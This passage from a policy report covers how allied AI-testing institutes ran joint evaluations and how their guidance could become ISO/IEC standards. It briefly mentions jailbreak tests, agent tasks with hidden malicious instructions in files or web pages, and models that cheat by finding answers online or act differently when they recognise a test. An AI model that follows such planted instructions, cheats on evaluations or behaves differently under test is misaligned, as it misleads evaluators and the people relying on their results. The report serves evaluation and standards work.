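The other alternative is for the United States, with or without its allies, to agree on a text with China and then take it to ISO/IEC. Fort reasons that other countries would probably follow standards that both leading AI powers support. A shared baseline might also reduce the competitive pressure to neglect safety. But industry, civil society and most of the world would have no part in the talks, and American officials distrust China's role in standards bodies. Fort also suspects that China would be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of countries more closely aligned with the United States,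 in which case the two governments might do better to meet alone.

When Fort wrote, there was little to test this against. Since then, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the talks an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

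In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US and China had launched a dialogue on AI. He said the two sides were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his words in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* relays a matching account from The Hindu.

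Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, although China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

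The politics are unsteady. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations, but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

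By late November, the talks had led to a plan for a warning channel and an expectation of sharing test methods. Neither government appears to have published a joint method or a draft standard. The warning channel fits Fort's view that incident response suits these two countries, and it is a good reason not to treat incident response as an allied project. On testing, the Americans could bring the Network's guide to the exchange, since it is already public. Chinese comments on the guide would show the allies what objections to expect in SC 42, and neither side would lose much by the exchange.

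### Signs of a bad choice

The clearest warning sign that a practice may not carry over to ISO/IEC is that it works only with secret test sets. Evaluators have good reasons to keep questions private, since developers may train on published ones and some questions are themselves hazardous. But a national body can't judge a test it can't see, and an evaluator outside the allied group can't run it. NIST also places test datasets in its middle tier, since people have to agree on what to test and how before they can agree on the questions. A better subject for a standard would be how to build and protect a private test set, including how to check the questions for errors.

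Another bad sign is content that goes out of date faster than ISO revises its standards. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argue that computation thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months. A fixed threshold in a standard with a five-year cycle would soon be useless or mislead anyone who still relied on it. Drafters could put the number in a separate document that is easier to update, and standardise only the method for choosing it.

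Access can also be a problem, because some tests need a version of the model without its safeguards, which a developer might give to a government institute but not to a private evaluator in Nairobi. If the allies make such access a requirement, most of the world's evaluators will be unable to comply. A trial with an evaluator outside the Network would reveal this before any submission.

The allies should also be wary of a practice if they can't describe its benefits in a way that someone could check. NIST has published a sketch of how to do this for AI standards by listing the work that goes into a standard and the outcomes expected from it, then measuring both before, during and after development. The allies could test benchmark reporting rules by checking whether two laboratories get closer scores for the same model once both follow the rules, but they would struggle to find a similar test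 for a common risk threshold.

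## Writing and testing the practice in the allied network

The International Network ran a rough version of that check just before its official launch. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, and their scores differed by several points. Members have since run two larger joint exercises, agreed on some principles and written a guide for evaluators.

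| Exercise | Results presented | Models | Tests | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | San Francisco, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Languages | Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts about five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore, with reruns in one language each by Japan and Australia |
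| Agents: data leaks and fraud | Vancouver, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, with two more as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: hacking | Vancouver, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | Britain, the EU, Australia |

### Why three institutes got different scores

Llama 3.1 405B was convenient for the pilot because Meta had released it openly, so no institute had to ask for access. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, members suspected that at least two of the three tests were saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the results to distinguish them. They went ahead anyway because they wanted to compare methods. The three teams met weekly and recorded their settings as they worked.

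On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's response and how long a response they allowed. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States is about the largest that chance would normally produce, given their reported margins of error.

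The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether a model will make something up. Here the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions and got 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining its prompts, and got 82.7. Debugging couldn't close this gap because nobody had made a mistake. The institutes concluded that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test.

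Only the United States ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had written the reasoning examples in English. Members decided that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and the next exercise relied on them.

### Testing in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes that exercise. Nine of the Network's ten members took part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, is not listed among them. Singapore AISI ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, Moonshot, and used a third model as an automatic judge. People at each institute then checked the judge's verdicts in one to three languages.

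This design removed most of the set-up differences that had affected the pilot and made the languages easier to compare, but it could not show whether nine institutes working separately would have reached the same results. Only Japan and Australia reran any of the tests, in Japanese and Mandarin, with slight changes to the computing environment.

Even with one institute running the tests, people disagreed about the results. Some annotators changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither verdict. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language, despite detailed guides and criteria they had discussed at length.

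The models' safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Vij and colleagues treat the figures as indicative, partly because they come from one run per language.

In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided flat refusals, which would seem impolite. One of the exercise's measures counted explicit refusals, so it may not measure quite the same thing in every language.

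### Testing agents

The agent exercise had the same nine participants. The United States was again not listed, although the hacking tests used an American version of the Cybench benchmark (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud. Agents received simulated tools and a mix of tasks. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Some were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. Others were ordinary requests that an agent could handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

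The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. With 156 tasks per language, a 46% score has a margin of sampling error of roughly eight points either way, so the exercise couldn't show whether small differences between languages were real.

It was more informative about scoring. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because the models were more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judge models marked it as a pass. The annotators also disagreed with one another, and weren't always sure, for example, whether it was acceptable to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

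France found that the judges' instructions needlessly asked them to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. The French institute wrote alternative instructions that told the judge to skip this step, give a verdict, and record whether the agent's tools had failed. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the larger model's safety.

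In the hacking tests, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Repeating each task reduced uncertainty up to about five attempts, after which more attempts made little difference.

Raising the temperature hurt only one of the two models, apparently because the other had settings that already limited its randomness. The Network's two accounts differ on which model was affected: Seah and colleagues' full report identifies it as Model E, and UK AISI's summary identifies it as Model F. The full report is probably right because it has the detailed results, but someone drafting a standard from the summary would not know that.

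Another result went out of date quickly. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and by mid-2026 it was reporting that higher limits change both measured capability and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve. A standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens would have led evaluators to underestimate newer models within a year. UK AISI's advice on choosing a limit has held up better. It recommends trying several limits and picking one beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

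In June 2026, Singapore and South Korea returned to a problem from the exercise, jointly testing whether agents mishandle sensitive data in ordinary use, without an attacker (Singapore AISI, 2026).

### A new name and eight principles

The Network started with a wider agenda than measurement. At its launch, it announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's fact sheet. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the members said they aimed to advance AI safety. When they renamed the Network in December 2025, they dropped "safety" and narrowed its focus to measurement and evaluation.

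The narrower remit probably made agreement easier, because ten governments can agree that a score needs a margin of error without agreeing on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. In February 2026, UK AISI published eight areas of consensus from the San Diego talks. The Network's July guide gives more specific advice on most of them.

| Agreed in February 2026 | Advice in the July 2026 guide | Could an outsider check it? |
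|---|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | State the purpose and define what the test measures before running it | Yes, if the statement carries a date |
| Be transparent and reproducible | Keep full logs, prompts, settings and the exact version of the code | Yes |
| Match the model's set-up to the purpose | Choose between best and typical performance, and document every change | Partly: the record shows what the evaluator tried, but not whether it was enough |
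| Build in quality checks | Read transcripts, start with small runs, compare automatic graders with people | Yes, though there is no minimum amount |
| Strengthen validity | Report uncertainty and make the test resemble real use | Partly |
| Report each evaluation separately | None | Yes |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | None | Hardly |
| Consider different languages and cultures | None | Not without a list of languages |

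The gap on languages is odd because two of the Network's exercises tested models in nine or ten languages. The absence of the two reporting principles is easier to explain, since members had not agreed how flexible a report template should be.

UK AISI listed that disagreement as one of five open questions. The others were whether evaluations should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should disclose, and how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it.

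Individual members then published their own answers to three of the Network's open questions. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, while withholding details such as test questions on chemical or biological hazards. The post also lists the EU AI Office as a contributor to the series. France's institute advises evaluators to work out which decision their results will inform and to begin with light tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that the whole system matters because that is what people use. These posts give each institute's own view, so the questions remain open for the Network as a whole.

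### Following the July 2026 guide

The Network, which now shortens its name to NAAIMES, sets out its guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a firm hires an evaluator to test how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guide, the evaluator first writes down why the firm wants to know and exactly what the test will measure. If the questions depend on more than one skill, the evaluator should measure each one separately.

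The evaluator next chooses among existing public tests, because the guide doesn't cover building new ones. The evaluator reads through the questions where possible and checks whether the test is too easy or too hard to distinguish good models. The model may also have seen the questions in training, which would inflate its score. Knowing how people do on the same test helps, since a score of 10% could be poor or impressive.

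Then the evaluator designs the procedure. Every model should be graded the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The evaluator tries out ideas on perhaps two to five questions, refines them on a larger set and records every version, including rejected ones. If another model does the grading, the evaluator checks a sample of its marks against human marks.

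The Network recommends small trial runs before the full test, and reading transcripts to look for problems that an average score would hide:

- The model may have cheated, for example by finding the answers online.
- It may have behaved differently because it recognised a test. Evaluators should report any sign of this, but a model that doesn't mention the test may still have noticed it.
- The provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal this.

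An outsider could check much of this from the evaluator's records. But the Network's guide leaves out red-teaming, agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. Much of the evidence on whether a frontier model is dangerous comes from tests like these. UK AISI says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

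### How much the guide owes to NIST AI 800-2

In early 2026, the US agency NIST released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, for public comment. The Network took its three design principles from the draft: make results comparable, make the test realistic and control costs. It also refers readers to the draft about ten times for more detail on subjects from choosing a test to writing the code.

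The Network's main addition is advice for third-party evaluators, especially on capability elicitation. Some of this advice comes from other members. For instance, the method for dividing up the questions follows a UK AISI protocol, and several passages on testing refer to a starter kit from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

Building on NIST's draft saved the members from starting from scratch, but it causes two problems for a text that might go to ISO/IEC. NIST can revise its draft without asking the other nine members, which could leave the Network's references pointing to advice that has changed. The terminology also differs, as NIST uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation".

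It is harder to tell what the guide took from the joint exercises. The Network says that it drew on members' work, and some of the advice matches the exercises' findings, such as recording several randomness settings and not only the temperature. But none of the 27 entries in the bibliography is a report on a joint exercise. An SC 42 delegate looking for the evidence behind a particular recommendation would have to work out how it relates to the exercises.

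### Texts that one government can issue alone

Governments have kept issuing their own texts alongside the Network's. On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. Unlike the Network's guide, which gives evaluators finished advice agreed by ten members, it is one institute's programme for practices that mostly still need work. If the practices prove useful, the institute could offer them to the Network or, through the British Standards Institution, to ISO/IEC.

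The same month in the United States, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a finished set of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI models, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May, about five months earlier.

No other government had to approve either text. That gives an institute a reason to publish alone when a subject is urgent, and to approach its allies only once it has a version it likes. Its allies must then decide whether to adopt that version or reopen it, the same choice that countries outside the Network would face in SC 42.

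### Mandates and access to models

The members want different things from the Network. The American institute says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It adds that the consensus reflects many of its own efforts, and promises to keep advocating for US interests. The British government talks mainly about public trust in AI and AI adoption. These aims don't conflict over margins of error, but they might over how much to disclose about a dangerous capability or whether to invite Chinese evaluators to try out a method.

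Access to models has already caused a dispute. UK AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites that report and a later one in the Telegraph, and says UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

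The public record is less complete than that suggests. The Indian Express reports that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. UK AISI did say in a September letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

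A dispute like this wouldn't stop most of the joint tests the Network has run. Every model in the pilot and the language exercise was open, so members could run it themselves. Only the exercise on leaks and fraud used closed models. In July 2026, two months before the dispute, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to check, because institutes need to try them on the strongest models, which companies usually keep closed. Britain and the United States jointly tested two such models in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If access depends on the US government's approval, other members might have to take an American result on trust, and they could hardly tell SC 42 that several countries had confirmed the method.

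### When a text is ready to leave the Network

The Network has no published test for deciding when a guide is ready for a standards body, but its record suggests that such a test should require members to show that the guide works in repeated trials. Two institutes would test the same model separately, using only the written guide, and compare their scores before exchanging any code. They would then fix the text and repeat the trial with another model and an evaluator from outside the Network.

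The July guide might not pass. An evaluator following it would have recorded the settings that caused the GSM8K discrepancy in 2024, so the teams could have found the cause sooner. The SQuAD discrepancy would probably have remained, because the guide lets evaluators adapt their prompts to their purpose. The British and American teams could both have followed it and still reported 73 and 83. To prevent this, the members would have to agree on how much effort evaluators should put into prompts, or have them report a range of scores from several levels of effort, as the pilot teams did.

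Trials also need enough tasks. If a model passes about half of them, each institute would need at least 760 independent tasks before a five-point gap between their results stood out from chance. The agent exercise had 156 tasks per language. Institutes can use fewer if they compare results task by task.

The members also need to agree on their terms. Their difference over elicitation is one example, and "evaluation" is another. The Network uses the word for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. Delegates from 49 countries, many of them working in a second language, would have trouble with the two meanings.

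The Network should also record its disagreements. The February list of open questions was a good start, and in the July guide the Network admits that it doesn't know which steps an evaluator on a small budget should prioritize. It would help to record what each side proposed and whether anyone tried it. Members could then show results, instead of repeating the argument, when a delegate from outside the Network raises the same objection.

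The clearest sign that a text isn't ready is a principle so general that no evaluator could fail it. "Make headline findings easy to understand" is sensible advice, but two auditors could read the same summary and disagree about whether it complied. The members could turn this advice into a rule by listing what every summary must contain, such as the score, its margin of error and whether safeguards were on.

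It is also a bad sign if one institute always runs the tests, because the text may then depend on that institute's software and habits. If members keep answering hard questions in separate blog posts, they may be putting off an argument that SC 42 will have anyway.

The guidance on agents will be a good test of this approach. In the 2025 exercise, people and judge models reading the same logs disagreed about whether an agent had passed when it started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. If the Network lets each evaluator decide how to score such cases, two institutes could report different pass rates for identical behaviour.

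## Getting a text into ISO/IEC: entry routes and ballots

Neither the Network nor any institute has standing in SC 42, so someone else must submit a text once the Network trusts it. Countries outside the Network then have most of the votes.

ISO and IEC used to share a common rulebook, with separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the joint technical committee to which SC 42 belongs. In May, ISO (2026) told its members that a single edition, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), would replace all of these on 5 October. The new edition ends two shortcuts that would have suited the two-stage route. The fast track sent an existing standard almost straight to an international vote, and JTC 1's transposition procedure did the same for specifications from approved outside organisations. One "adoption process" now replaces both, so older advice about fast-tracking an allied text is out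 of date.

### Who can propose a text

A national body can propose a project to SC 42. So can SC 42's secretariat, another committee, ISO's chief executive, the board that oversees technical work, or an organisation with "category A" liaison status. An institute would normally propose one through its national body or a category A organisation.

The national body has to consider all the relevant interests in its country, so an institute can't simply hand over a draft. In the United States, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants in its AI committee, which prepares the US positions. If NIST wanted to submit a Network text, some of the companies affected by the text would help decide whether it went forward. An institute could therefore have to negotiate a text with its allies, then at home, and then in SC 42.

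The European Commission could also sponsor a text. ISO lists it as a category A liaison, so it can propose projects and nominate experts, who may lead those projects. Its AI Office already works in the Network. The OECD and MLCommons have the same status and could do the same.

The Network probably couldn't get category A status, because ISO/IEC requires category A organisations to be legal entities and open to members worldwide or across a broad region. The Network chooses its members and doesn't appear to be a legal entity. Category C looks more realistic. It lets a non-profit organisation with relevant expertise and a consensus process join a particular working group, if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve. The Network couldn't propose or lead a project this way, but it could explain its recommendations to the people drafting the standard. Its representatives would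 speak for the whole Network, so the ten members would first need to agree on a position.

Experts whom a national body sends to a working group act in a personal capacity, so an institute scientist who joins the group may agree to drop part of the institute's own text.

### A new project with a draft attached

The ordinary route starts with a proposal for a new project. The proposer must supply at least an outline, and should attach a first draft if possible. The proposer also nominates a project leader and explains how the work fits the committee's plan.

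| Stage | Who acts | Time for votes or comments | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least five yes voters that nominate experts |
| Working draft | Experts revise the text | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee draft | SC 42's members comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
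| Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies may vote | 6 weeks | The same two tests |

With one committee draft and the standard periods, voting and commenting take 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to write the text and answer comments. ISO's head office automatically cancels a project that hasn't reached its final vote within 36 months. The project must also reach the enquiry stage six months before that deadline. The committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. ISO/IEC 23894, which took three years and eight months, would probably have needed it.

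Two exceptions to these time limits could help with frontier testing. The time laboratories spend trying out a method and comparing their results doesn't count toward the 36 months, so SC 42 could repeat the Network's trials with evaluators from other countries. SC 42 can also register an immature subject, perhaps agent evaluation, as a preliminary project, which has no target date but lapses after 24 months.

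The attached draft gives the experts a starting point, but the proposer has no special right to defend it. The working group can rewrite any of it within the agreed scope, and widening that scope takes a two-thirds vote. The committee must respond to every comment it receives. The drafters can make technical changes after the enquiry vote if there is another vote. No technical changes are allowed after the final vote.

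The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. That saves at least eight weeks but removes the main opportunity for countries outside the working group to shape the content before they vote. For a text that started in a closed group, losing that opportunity would outweigh the time saved.

### Adopting a finished text

Under the new adoption process, SC 42 can turn an outside document into an international standard without redrafting it. Any participating member, the secretariat or a category A organisation can propose the document if its publisher consents. The proposer must show that copyright and patent questions are settled, that the text doesn't conflict with an existing international standard, and that someone will maintain it.

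Participating members then vote for four weeks on whether to start, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. If the chair decides to proceed, all national bodies vote for 12 weeks, and the text must pass the same two tests as an ordinary enquiry draft. The votes take 16 weeks in all, and there is no separate final ballot.

The committee can't edit the text during this process. If the draft passes and the comments can wait, ISO publishes it unchanged and keeps the comments for a later revision. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, adoption ends, and the document can enter the ordinary process only if the proposer allowed for this on the submission form. If an allied group refused to allow it, the other countries could only accept the text as written or reject it.

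An organisation can also apply to become a "recognised submitter", which lets it submit its own documents. Approval requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot, and the status lasts two years at first. This might suit the Network because it plans more than one guide, but each guide would face the same votes as one from a national body. The Network would have to submit its first document within six months, or a year with an extension.

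One advantage of adoption for evaluators is that the Network could leave its guide free online while ISO sold the international edition, because the original publisher keeps the copyright in its own version.

The July 2026 guide would be a weak candidate for submission. ISO/IEC tells committees to avoid giving preference to the requirements of particular countries, and delegates could object that the guide relies on a NIST draft. The Network would do better to copy the advice it needs from that draft into the guide before anyone submits it.

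The chair decides whether comments require immediate changes, working with the secretariat and consulting ISO's head office. Wael Diab, SC 42's chair until the end of 2027, comes from the American national body, which also runs the secretariat. The rules require the chair and secretariat to set aside national positions, and the chair has no vote. But if an American chair published an American-influenced text over other countries' objections, those countries might doubt his impartiality. Votes on finished texts have caused similar disputes before.

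### Quicker documents that are not full standards

SC 42 can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. The proposal needs the same two-thirds vote and five sets of experts as a full standard, and the working group can rewrite the draft just as freely. But the result goes to a single eight-week vote. Only participating members' votes count, and two-thirds of them must be in favour.

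A Technical Specification takes 20 weeks of voting if the proposal ballot lasts 12 weeks, plus drafting time. The 36-month limit also applies, without the extension. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, so an auditor could check an evaluator's work against it, and SC 42 can later convert it into a full standard. The format would suit capability elicitation.

A Publicly Available Specification is faster. SC 42 can still publish this kind of document, although the transposition procedure of the same name, which produced full international standards, has been abolished. The committee can use it to adopt an outside text when there is an urgent market need. The chair can start the only required vote, which lasts eight weeks and passes with a simple majority of the participating members voting. If the committee then wants more than editorial changes, it must hold another vote.

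The drawback is that the committee must turn the specification into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. Governments may also hesitate to cite it in law, because it isn't a full international standard. But its short life gives countries that dislike the text a reason to tolerate it, since they will have a chance to replace it. They can also publish a competing specification in the meantime.

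SC 42 can also publish a Technical Report, which contains information but no recommendations. The Network could offer the results of its joint tests in this form, so delegates could see the evidence behind a proposed rule.

### What nine votes can do

SC 42 has grown from 31 participating (voting) members in December 2020, according to ISO, to 49 in what appears to be its latest published total.

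Most of the Network's countries are clearly active in SC 42. *Participation in international standardisation*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists SC 42 among the country's participating memberships. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) names past or present officers of SC 42 and its joint groups from seven of the other eight countries. The calculation below assumes that Kenya is also a participating member and that all nine vote yes.

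Suppose 35 of the 49 participating members vote yes or no on an enquiry draft and the other 14 abstain. Participating members have a duty to vote, but an abstention satisfies it, and ISO/IEC encourages countries to abstain when they lack experts on a subject. Many might abstain on frontier testing. Suppose also that five countries outside the participating membership vote, for a total of 40 yes-or-no votes.

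The draft must pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the 35 participating members must vote yes, which means 24 of them.
- No more than a quarter of all 40 votes can be noes, which means 10 at most.

Only 10 noes are allowed, so the draft needs 30 yes votes: the Network's nine and 21 from countries outside it. Eleven noes would block it, even if 24 participating members voted yes and the first test was met.

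| Votes cast | Most noes the draft can survive | Yes votes needed besides the Network's nine |
|---|---|---|
| 30, all from participating members | 7 | 14 |
| 40, with 35 from participating members | 10 | 21 |
| 60, with all 49 participating members | 15 | 36 |

The nine could pass a draft on their own only if no more than three countries voted no and everyone else abstained. Blocking a draft would be easier. If 35 or fewer countries voted, nine noes would be more than a quarter of the votes, which is enough to reject it.

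ISO discards a no vote that has no technical comments. If two of the 11 no votes in the example lacked them, there would be nine no votes out of 38, or about 24%, and the draft would pass. A country that objects to the Network's closed membership would also need a technical objection for its no vote to count.

The voters may also include members of committees other than SC 42. In 2021 SC 42 proposed working on AI testing with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, and by November 2024 the two had a joint working group with a British convenor from each side. According to an ISO notice published by the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), participating members of all the committees involved in such a project will count equally in the enquiry and final votes. The Directives mention a single ballot in the lead committee but do not specify whose votes count. Anyone proposing a testing standard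 should ask the committee manager for the list of voters before looking for support.

### Choosing a route

The table uses the same example, with 35 participating members and five other countries voting. The last two columns are judgements.

| Route | Time for votes and comments | Support needed | Chance of keeping the text intact | Risk of resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project | 38 weeks, plus drafting | 24 yes votes to start, then no more than 10 noes in each later vote | Low | Low |
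| Adoption as a standard | 16 weeks, or 24 for a new recognised submitter | 24 yes votes to start, then no more than 10 noes | High if it passes | High |
| Technical Specification | 20 weeks, plus drafting | 24 yes votes to start and 24 to publish | Low | Low |
| Publicly Available Specification | 8 weeks | 18 yes votes | High if it passes | Moderate |

Adoption is the closest replacement for the old fast track. In principle it fits the two-stage route best, but it is the most demanding route for countries that had no part in the allied stage. They vote once on the whole text and can't amend it, though a quarter of them can block it. Adoption makes more sense for a text already used in many countries, because delegates would then be approving something their own industries know.

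For benchmark reporting, the allies could combine two routes. They could publish the Network's disclosure list as a Publicly Available Specification. In the example, this would need only nine yes votes from outside the Network. At the same time, a national body could propose a new project that uses the specification as its first draft. Evaluators would have an official text within months, and delegates from other countries could rewrite the lasting version.

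This plan would fail if the allies treated the quick specification as the real standard. If the new project never started, or its leaders rejected every substantial change, delegates would have good reason to think the second stage was only for show.

### Signs of trouble

Expert nominations give the earliest warning that few countries outside the Network are interested. A project needs experts from at least five participating members that vote yes, but the Network's countries could supply all five, so meeting the requirement is weak evidence of wider interest. Several experts from countries outside the Network would be a better sign, especially if those countries have evaluators who would use the standard. If the working group later falls below five countries and a new call for experts fails, the committee needs special permission to continue.

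ISO/IEC allows fewer than five countries when only a very small number have the necessary knowledge. The allies might want to ask for this on a subject like capability elicitation, but if so few countries can contribute, the text probably isn't ready for an international committee, and the allies' time would be better spent training evaluators in other countries.

In an adoption, the four-week ballot helps predict the result of the enquiry ballot. Suppose 24 participating members vote to start and 11 vote against. The proposal meets the two-thirds requirement, but if the same countries vote the same way in the enquiry ballot and all five other voters vote yes, the draft fails because 11 of the 40 votes are against it. A proposer who wins the first ballot this narrowly should consider withdrawing the text and reopening it as an ordinary project. If an ordinary project's enquiry draft fails,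 SC 42 can still publish it as a Technical Specification, and the same 24 to 11 vote would be enough to approve it.

Many abstentions are a subtler problem, though a proposer may welcome them because they make a draft easier to pass. If 15 countries support a standard and 30 abstain, the vote shows only that few countries objected. If evaluators in those 30 countries lacked the experts to judge the text, they may also lack the means to follow it.

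One or two rounds of comments on committee drafts are normal, but if the same objection returns in a third, the project is using up its 36 months on a disagreement that more drafting may not resolve. The proposer can still narrow the scope to the parts that delegates accept. A reporting standard, for example, might keep its rules on margins of error and model versions and leave the disputed rules on prompting effort for another project.

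## Two current attempts: NIST's zero drafts and Singapore's generative AI testing standard

The United States and Singapore are both trying to turn their own work on AI into ISO/IEC standards. NIST is writing nearly complete texts, its "zero drafts", before it offers anything to SC 42, whereas Singapore took a proposal to SC 42 early and is negotiating the wording there. Singapore's project has been under way since September 2025. There appears to be no public record of NIST submitting either of its two texts.

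### Why NIST writes the draft first

NIST launched the zero drafts project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long to develop and that too few kinds of experts help write them. NIST considers the two problems especially hard to solve together. A committee with more members usually has more disagreements to settle.

NIST's zero drafts project moves the wide consultation to a stage when nobody has a vote. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a draft, and takes comments on each. It then offers the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a new project. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists four channels for comments: email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, NIST's AI consortium, and a working group that coordinates AI standards.

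NIST began with four possible topics and chose two after hearing from the public: the documentation of AI models and data, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It set aside a map of terms for AI system designs and a standard on technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, though it may return to them. NIST also adjusted the scope of the chosen topics to reduce overlap with existing standards projects.

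NIST calls the zero drafts its own proposals and expects that a standards body will probably change them.

### An outline on testing that leaves out test methods

In July 2025, NIST published an outline for its text on testing, *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the US committee for SC 42. That committee would decide whether to propose it as a new project. NIST expects to have no more influence after that than any other contributor to a national body, and it doesn't plan to maintain the text.

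The standard would mainly settle vocabulary and process. NIST uses "evaluation" for the general activity and gives the other three terms narrower meanings. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Term | NIST's meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Judging how far something meets documented criteria, by any suitable method | A hospital compares three chatbots before buying one |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets the specification its builders worked to | The supplier checks that the chatbot handles every language in the contract |
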